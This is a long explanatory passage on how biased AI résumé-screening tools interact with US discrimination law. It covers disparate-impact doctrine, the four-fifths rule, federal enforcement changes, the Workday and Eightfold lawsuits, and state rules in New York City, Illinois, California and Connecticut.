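*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people and 1,526 screening tasks. Its lead researcher, Kyra Wilson, also co-wrote the earlier audit of embedding models. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was an unqualified man. Each participant did the task in four ways: without AI recommendations, and with simulated ones that were neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The moderate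 bias in favor of white candidates for high-status jobs matched the rates the researchers had measured in real models.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favored the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, whether that group was white or non-white. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor could be swayed by them in some circumstances.

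Participants who rejected the unqualified man had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The AI's recommendations mostly determined which group got the extra place, so the 90% figure does not mean that people knowingly chose worse candidates. Participants might have resisted more if the AI had recommended someone clearly weaker, but real recruiters also have to choose between candidates who are about equally good.

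Taking a test of unconscious associations before screening increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13%. This modest gain came from a single session, and the experiment did not measure whether it lasts. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem.

Grounding makes invented facts easier for a reviewer to catch, because the reviewer can check them against the résumé. It helps less with biased recommendations, because each one may look reasonable and the bias may be visible only across hundreds of them. An employer could ask reviewers to record their own choices before they see the AI's. This might help, since participants chose evenly when they worked without AI, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it.

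## Does US discrimination law excuse a tool that used only what applicants supplied?

No. An employer can be liable for a hiring practice that excludes more of one group than another, even if every fact it relied on was true and came from the applicants. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it relates to the job, and accurate facts can help show this but aren't enough on their own. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law, so as of December 2026 most cases depend on private plaintiffs and the states.

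Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute, forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

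Duke Power judged applicants by diplomas, which are true facts that applicants supply about themselves, and by test scores, which come from their own answers, but this did not excuse the company. The lower courts had also found that it did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that good intentions could not save a requirement that excluded Black workers for no job-related reason.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, is hostile to how agencies apply the doctrine but sets out the statutory test clearly. In practice, a claim has four parts:

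1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice.
2. The applicant shows that the practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
3. The employer has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
4. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

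If group B is women, the employer would have to justify the earlier rule that rejects everyone with a career gap. The practice is easy to identify, and the difference between the two selection rates gives a *z* of about 9.8, which is too large to attribute to chance.

#### Identifying the practice

An LLM makes the first part harder. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most of the better jobs went to white people. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had to show which of the company's practices caused the difference. If a model reads a whole résumé and returns a single number, applicants may not be able to tell how many points they lost for a career gap.

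The 1991 statute makes an exception when an applicant can show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis. The whole process then counts as one practice, so the applicant could challenge the LLM's score as a whole, but would still need data on who passed.

#### Proving that the practice relates to the job

Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. An employer might be able to justify the requirement for warehouse work but could not for accounting work. Congress never defined "job related" or "business necessity", so courts have had to decide how strictly to apply those terms.

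The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also contain the four-fifths rule, recognise three kinds of evidence that a selection method is valid:

| Kind of evidence | What the employer shows | Example for a bookkeeping job |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict performance | People with higher scores make fewer errors in the accounts |
| Content | The test samples the work itself | Candidates reconcile a short set of accounts |
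| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters for the job | A test of attention to detail, with evidence that bookkeepers need it |

None of these depends on where the facts came from. If career gaps don't predict bookkeeping performance, the employer has little defence, even if every candidate reported their gaps accurately. If gaps do predict performance, the employer has a stronger one, but a rejected applicant could propose a short accounts test as an alternative with less disparate impact.

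Grounding can still help an employer's defence, because a score based on an invented qualification is hard to justify and a record of the facts the tool received makes validation easier. But accuracy is not an element of the claim. A tool that invented job titles equally often for men and women, with equal effects on their chances, would be flawed but would not necessarily violate Title VII.

### Why a balanced final result is not a defence

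Many employers use AI to screen applications and leave the final choice to people. If the AI rejects more women but managers hire equal shares of men and women in the end, the employer might argue that it has not harmed women as a group.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state required employees to pass a written test before it would consider them for promotion to supervisor.

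| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

The impact ratio for the test was 0.68, but the employer promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white candidates. The Court held, five to four, that the final result did not excuse the test. Title VII protects individuals, and a person eliminated by an unjustified test gains nothing when the employer promotes another member of the same group.

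The same reasoning applies to a résumé screener. If it wrongly rejects Maria Lopez because of her career gap, the employer can't defend that decision by pointing to the women it hired. An employer therefore can't tell from its final hiring figures alone whether its AI tool creates a legal risk.

### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is a guideline for enforcement agencies, not part of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but courts can use other measures.

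Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may mean little when the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 may still show adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, *z* is 7.1, so chance can't explain the gap, and the vendor can't show that the tool is lawful by citing the ratio alone.

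Under the guidelines, employers should also measure impact job by job. A vendor can't use equal selection rates in sales jobs to offset a disparity in engineering jobs, so the pooled pymetrics figures could pass while individual positions failed. But if the overall process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't ask the employer to examine each stage. After *Teal*, this enforcement policy does not protect an employer from a private lawsuit.

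The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups. It does not apply to age or disability claims.

#### Did the rule change in 2025 or 2026?

The text of the guidelines did not change in 2025, and in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel described them as still in effect, although it considered them unlawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The planned rescission would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. On that schedule, the four-fifths rule is still formally in force at the EEOC in December 2026, but probably not for much longer.

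Other agencies have begun to drop the guidelines too. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations.

Rescission would not change Title VII's disparate-impact provision. Courts could still consider impact ratios and significance tests, as they do other statistical evidence. Employers would lose a familiar standard for when to investigate a tool, as well as official guidance on how to validate one.

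### When does reacting to a name count as disparate treatment?

Suppose an audit using paired résumés finds that a tool consistently gives lower scores to those with women's names. Title VII doesn't let an employer defend disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) as a business necessity, but showing that the discrimination was intentional is difficult.

The audit closely matches one part of the legal test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that sex is a cause of a decision if changing only the person's sex would change the outcome. But the Court has also described disparate treatment as requiring a discriminatory intent or motive, and it is unclear how this applies to a model. An applicant would have a stronger case against an employer that saw the audit results and kept using the tool than against one that did not know about them.

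An applicant who can't prove intent can still challenge the scoring as a practice with a disparate impact. The employer would then have to show that lowering scores for women's names helps it choose bookkeepers, which seems nearly impossible.

The employer's reason matters even more when it uses a proxy. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It held that the state had not intentionally discriminated just because it knew the preference would disadvantage women. The state would have had to adopt the preference at least partly because of that effect. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but the distinction is also useful under Title VII. An employer commits disparate treatment if it penalises career gaps to avoid hiring mothers, but probably not if it does so because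 it values recent experience. In the second case, it may still have to defend the rule's disparate impact.

A model can fall between these examples. If it infers from "women's rowing club" that Maria is a woman and lowers her score for that reason, her sex has affected the result even though the employer never mentioned it. An auditor could test for this by changing "women's" to "men's" and nothing else.

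Men and white applicants have the same protection. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts can't impose an extra burden on members of majority groups who bring disparate-treatment claims. This matters for current tools because many of the name audits found small preferences for women or Black candidates.

### Why fixing a disparity can create another claim

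In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a lawsuit, and it did not have one.

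An employer that sees a low impact ratio after its AI tool has scored real applicants could face the same problem. To justify throwing out the scores because of race, it needs strong evidence, in addition to the ratio, that the tool fails the job-relatedness test or that an equally good alternative exists.

The employer has more freedom before it uses the tool. The Court noted in *Ricci* that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This is a good reason to compare different models and criteria on past applications before scoring any current applicants.

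The 1991 statute also forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If women average three points less than men, an employer can't add three points to every woman's score or set the pass mark at 72 for women and 75 for men. The employer can stop deducting points for career gaps if it does so for everyone.

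Editing a model's internal representation of race or sex is harder to classify. A vendor could argue that Karvonen and Marks's method prevents the model from using the trait, but a rejected applicant could reply that the method changes scores according to how strongly each résumé signals race or sex. It is unsettled whether the ban covers this kind of edit, or whether an LLM's résumé score counts as a "test".

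The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view than *Ricci* requires. Its opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. That casts doubt on choosing one of two equally accurate models because it has a better impact ratio for race. Yet under the 1991 statute, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact, and it can't identify one without comparing results by race. The opinion does not fully resolve this conflict.

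### The federal retreat from enforcement

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281; JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In September 2025, the EEOC told its offices to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. By June 2026, according to the National Law Review, it had stopped enforcing such claims and issued a national plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

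The commission has also withdrawn related guidance. On June 29, 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence. On October 28, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. A conviction is another true fact that can exclude more of one group than another. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised the commission's advice on background checks for demanding too much proof that the checks predict an employee's behaviour.

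In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the workforce reports that many employers have to file, known as EEO-1 to EEO-6. These reports cover employees, not everyone who applied, so they cannot show whether a résumé screener is biased. Ending them would still make it harder to identify employers that deserve a closer look.

#### The case for the retreat

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers towards hiring by race. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to watch its racial totals and adjust its decisions to improve them. The opinion cites *Ricci* as an example of this pressure.

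It also objects to the burden of validation. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A large vendor can hire specialists, but a small employer that wants to give applicants a short accounts test probably can't.

The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. That would change the result for many hiring tools. Suppose that career gaps don't predict bookkeeping performance, but the employer sincerely believes that they do:

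| Issue | If the employer must prove the link to the job | Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule relate to the job? | The employer loses if it has no evidence that gaps affect performance | A plausible reason, such as rusty skills, would probably be enough |
| Could the employer use an accounts test instead? | The applicant doesn't need this argument, because the employer has already lost | The applicant must prove that the test works equally well and imposes no greater cost or burden |

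#### The case against it

In a reply to the opinion, law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that it misdescribes the standard of proof and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reproduces part of their argument, which defends disparate impact doctrine as a protection against practices that exclude people arbitrarily and without justification.

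The wording of the 1991 statute supports them on the important question of who bears the burden of persuasion. Congress required the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, which overrode the part of *Wards Cove* that had left that burden with the worker. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job related, which gives much of the burden back to the worker.

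Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. The test under disparate-impact law is whether the tool measures what the job requires. A manager who invents a pointless requirement may have a hidden motive that a court can uncover, but a model may penalise applicants from women's colleges, as Amazon's did, without anyone at the company wanting that result. If liability depends on likely intent, employers will escape it for many harmful tools.

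The constitutional question remains open. The Supreme Court declined to decide it in *Ricci*, and Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to.

### What applicants can still do

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion has not changed the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that private claims and state-law claims remain available.

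An applicant who wants to sue under Title VII still has to file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The commission can decline to pursue the charge and issue a notice of the right to sue. The applicant then has 90 days to go to court, but without the benefit of a government investigation.

That is a serious loss in AI cases, because rejected applicants often don't know that an employer used AI and rarely have data on how other applicants fared. Title VII also provides less money for disparate impact than for intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who proves disparate impact may get back pay, a court order and legal fees, but not damages for emotional distress or punitive damages.

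Age and disability claims follow somewhat different rules. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims for age in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring these claims, though their decisions don't bind courts in California. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion.

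The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person with a disability unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. Someone whose career gap came from medical treatment may therefore have a claim without showing a statistical disparity between groups.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important test of these rules for AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in federal court in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and manage job applications. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. According to a May order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), he alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time.

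Mobley attended Morehouse, a historically Black college, so his résumé can signal his race without stating it. He also alleges that one Workday feature can detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday told the court that this feature only connects employers to other companies' AI tools.

#### Can the vendor be liable?

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday did not employ Mobley or decide whom its customers would hire. Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was still covered as an indirect employer, an agent of its customers or an employment agency. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, arguing that vendors act as employment agencies when they automatically reject or advance candidates.

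In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory and allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional hiring role, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's software. Mobley had described one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin rejected the employment-agency theory. She also dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

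Under the ruling, a vendor of a grounded tool may be liable if employers let its software reject applicants, even if the vendor writes no job advertisements and hires nobody.

#### The age collective

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective action for the age claim. People have to opt into a collective, whereas a class action for damages usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that Mobley had proposed to cover people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and been denied employment recommendations.

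Workday objected that its tools worked differently for different employers and that applicants had different qualifications. The judge found that neither point prevented the applicants from proceeding together at that stage. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she described their common injury as losing the chance to compete on an equal footing. An applicant could suffer that injury even if someone better qualified would have got the job.

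Workday said in its filings that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period. Recruiters also use the software to record their own decisions, so AI did not necessarily reject all of those applications. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for preliminary approval a low bar, and the court did not decide in its order whether the tools discriminated.

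#### The June 2026 ruling

On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin mostly refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' new claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that she allowed claims under California law even for applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

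She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in their employment history. This is the part of the case closest to Maria's situation. Applicants normally supply their own employment dates, and the gap between them can be accurate. The judge did not treat that as a reason to dismiss the claim, but she has not decided whether Workday's tools penalise gaps.

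Workday responded that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". It also said that it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. If the first statement is true, it is a good defense against a claim that the software reads an applicant's race and lowers the score, but not against a disparate-impact claim, which can succeed even if the tool never receives a protected trait. To defend against a disparate-impact claim, Workday would need its test results or evidence that the qualifications predict job performance.

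#### Workday's November 2026 filings

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break it up, and separately opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which concern three features:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
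- Spotlight measures how well an application matches an open position.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider for a new job.

Workday's Candidate Skills Match is a useful test of whether candidate-supplied facts prevent discrimination, because its comparison starts with the candidate's own résumé. The plaintiffs can challenge it without alleging that it invented anything. To win on disparate impact, they would have to show that the match scores excluded more people from a protected group. Workday could then try to show that the scores reflect what each job requires.

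Workday argues that the applicants' cases are too different to decide together. Two companies built the three features with different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

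Members of the age collective must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled at least one of the challenged features and nearly 500 had not. If those figures are right, many members may have applied only to employers that never used the AI.

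Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so similar reports don't show that the features had no effect. It would be better to compare the shares of older and younger applicants who advanced with each feature on and off.

The plaintiffs don't seem to have that comparison for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. A company that doesn't collect applicants' ages can't easily use them to discriminate, but the missing data also makes it harder for anyone to prove or disprove a disparate impact.

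Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people would pay for an expert study of an AI tool over one rejection. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The contrasting case against Eightfold

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants allege that the company built profiles using outside data they had not supplied. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

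The main federal claim relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers and lenders. Where the act applies, an employer must tell the applicant about the report and get permission to obtain it. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy so the person can dispute errors. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that Eightfold's scores favored any race, sex or age group.

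*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether AI scoring tools trigger these reporting duties. As in *Mobley*, the allegations remain unproven.

A tool limited to facts that candidates supply would avoid the allegation about secretly gathered data. It might still fall under the act, because the definition of a consumer reporting agency includes companies that evaluate information about people for others, as well as those that collect it. A vendor that scores résumés for employers could therefore face an argument that its score is a report, even if every fact behind it came from the applicant.

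## What do the rules on automated hiring tools require?

The main rules on automated hiring differ widely in what they require, but none exempts a tool because its facts came from the candidate. Illinois and California forbid tools with discriminatory effects, and Connecticut has ruled out AI as an excuse for discrimination. New York City makes employers publish impact ratios. Colorado will make employers tell rejected applicants what part the software played, starting in January 2027. The EU has the most detailed rules, which cover how developers build and test hiring tools, but it has postponed them until December 2027.

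Whether a rule applies usually depends on what the tool produces. For example, a rule may treat a grounded tool that scores Maria Lopez's résumé out of 100 differently from one that only summarises it for a recruiter.

| Rule | Covers the score? | Covers the summary? | What it regulates | Names proxies? | Who is responsible? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if it weighs heavily in the decision | Probably not | Disclosure of outcomes | No | Employer or employment agency | Yes |
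| Illinois, HB 3773 | Yes | Probably | Outcomes, one input and notice | ZIP codes only | Employer | Yes |
| California, 2025 regulations | Yes | Yes, if it helps someone decide | Outcomes, some inputs and records | Yes, with a definition | Employer and its agents | Yes |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Yes, if it is a substantial factor | Only if it is a substantial factor | Discrimination, later also notice | No | Employer | Partly |
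| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, if it materially influences the decision | No, if it contains no influential inference | Disclosure, correction and human review | No | Employer and developer | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably, if it helps evaluate candidates | Data, design and testing | No | Developer and employer | Not for hiring tools |

The entries marked "probably" are interpretations of the legal text, not court rulings. All six rules concern employers' decisions, so they mostly don't cover a tool that Maria uses to write her own résumé, even if the tool describes women less favorably than men.

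### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates about the tool. The duties fall on the employer or employment agency, not the vendor.

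The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor uses ordinary selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

scoring rate = applicants from the group who score above the median ÷ all applicants from the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

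The median may be far from the employer's real cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for women at that cutoff is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43.

The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff might cite the figure in a discrimination case. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether high scorers do the job well. If a penalty for career gaps lowered women's scores, the ratio might fall, but the law wouldn't require anyone to find the cause.

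The ratios leave out applicants who don't state their sex or race, and the auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Under certain conditions, employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies. Pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did with the pymetrics data.

#### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies to a score only if the employer considers nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside the résumé may decide that no audit is required, and the city can't easily check whether that is correct.

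The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one. These were only potential violations, but the difference is too large to attribute to borderline cases.

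According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble detecting violations by employers that neither disclosed their AI nor posted an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely could therefore be harder to catch than one that published a flawed audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Illinois: discriminatory effects and ZIP codes

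Illinois HB 3773, which the General Assembly enacted as *Public Act 103-0804*, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected class, and it covers recruitment and hiring. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a model that receives only a résumé fits the definition.

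An applicant doesn't have to show that the employer meant to discriminate, according to a comment by the law firm Mayer Brown in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

The act also forbids employers "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Candidates routinely supply their ZIP codes as part of their address, and the codes are normally accurate, so Illinois has explicitly banned one use of a true, candidate-supplied fact. It is less clear whether the ban covers screening by commuting distance, a measure that Evolv found useful but chose not to use. An employer could argue that it used the ZIP code to measure distance, not race, though the general ban on discriminatory effects might still apply.

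Career gaps, languages and women's colleges aren't mentioned, so an applicant would have to challenge their use under the general ban. The act also refers to effects on "employees", which it defines to include applicants for apprenticeships without mentioning ordinary job applicants. A defendant could argue that ordinary applicants aren't covered, though excluding them would make little sense in a provision on recruitment and hiring.

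Employers must also give notice that they are using AI. Illinois published draft rules on the timing and form of the notice in May 2026, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). It withdrew them in June and cancelled the hearing. The duty to give notice still applies, even though employers can't be sure what satisfies it, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

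### California: a definition of proxy

California's regulations give the clearest guidance on how discrimination law applies to a grounded tool. They took effect on October 1, 2025, the date announced in the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that council members said the regulations adapt the state's existing discrimination act and are not new law.

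The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any computational process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one. Its examples include screening résumés for particular terms and using games to assess applicants. Employers have to keep certain data, including data "provided by or about individual applicants".

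The regulations define a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". Employers may not use a proxy that discriminates unless they have a valid defence. The regulations don't specify how close the correlation must be. In the earlier worked example, someone with a career gap had a two-in-three chance of belonging to group B. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that is close enough.

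An applicant might not have to prove that a career gap is a proxy, because the employer must justify any neutral-looking tool that has an adverse impact, as under Title VII. California measures adverse impact by the 1978 version of the federal Uniform Guidelines, so the four-fifths rule will probably still apply there even if the EEOC rescinds it.

#### True facts an employer may not use freely

Some provisions limit the use of facts that applicants supply. One concerns software that ranks applicants by when they can work, which can disadvantage those whose religion or disability restricts their hours. If the ranking has an adverse impact, the employer must justify it as a business necessity, and the software must let applicants request an accommodation. These requirements apply even when applicants enter their schedules accurately.

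Most employers in California also may not consider a conviction before making a conditional job offer, even if the applicant volunteers it. If a grounded model found a conviction in a cover letter and lowered the applicant's score, it would be using true information that the employer may not yet consider. A support check would pass the conviction because it appears in the cover letter, so the vendor would need a separate filter to remove it.

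The rules also cover how an employer collects facts. Questions that directly or indirectly identify someone's protected trait are unlawful without a valid defence, whether they come from a person or a program. According to the council's announcement, tests and puzzle games may also count as unlawful medical inquiries if they elicit information about a disability.

#### Testing, records and vendors

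Anti-bias testing counts as evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. It can also consider the absence of testing. An employer that tested its own bookkeeping vacancies last month and dropped a criterion that failed has a much better argument than one with an old certificate from its vendor. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.6 and did nothing may have created evidence against itself.

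Employers must keep the system's data for four years, which could give plaintiffs the applicant data they often lack. Unless another law prohibits it, employers must also record each applicant's race, sex and national origin. Any form they use for this must be separate or detachable from the application, which is similar to the two-file arrangement for redacted applications.

An agent that screens applicants for an employer also counts as an employer, which is similar to Judge Lin's reasoning in the Workday case. Bloomberg Law notes that the council left the broader question of AI developers' liability to the legislature.

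### Connecticut: can an employer blame the AI?

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, the use of automated hiring technology "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint against an employer. The governor signed the act on May 27, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, and this provision took effect on October 1.

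The employer can still dispute the complaint on other grounds, for example by showing that the applicant lacked a required licence. It probably can't avoid liability by blaming its vendor. *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making*, on the website of the state business group CBIA, warns that an employer may be responsible even when a third party's platform produced the result. As in California, a court may consider anti-bias testing, but the Connecticut text doesn't mention a lack of testing.

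From October 1, 2027, employers must give applicants written notice before making a decision in which an automated tool is a substantial factor. The notice must name the tool and describe the categories of personal data, where the data came from and how the tool will assess it. For a grounded tool, the source listed might be "your application". That would reassure a candidate who worries about social media searches, but it wouldn't show how many points an applicant loses for a career gap. The description of how the tool assesses data might include this, but companies can withhold trade secrets. Only the attorney general can enforce these notice duties.

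The discrimination statute that SB 5 amends already restricts some proxies, though SB 5 itself doesn't mention them. With exceptions, an employer may not ask for an applicant's age or graduation date on an initial application, or ask about family responsibilities. These rules limit what the employer may ask, so if Maria includes her graduation year on her résumé without being asked, a grounded model can still receive it and estimate her age.

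### Colorado: a repeal before the law took effect

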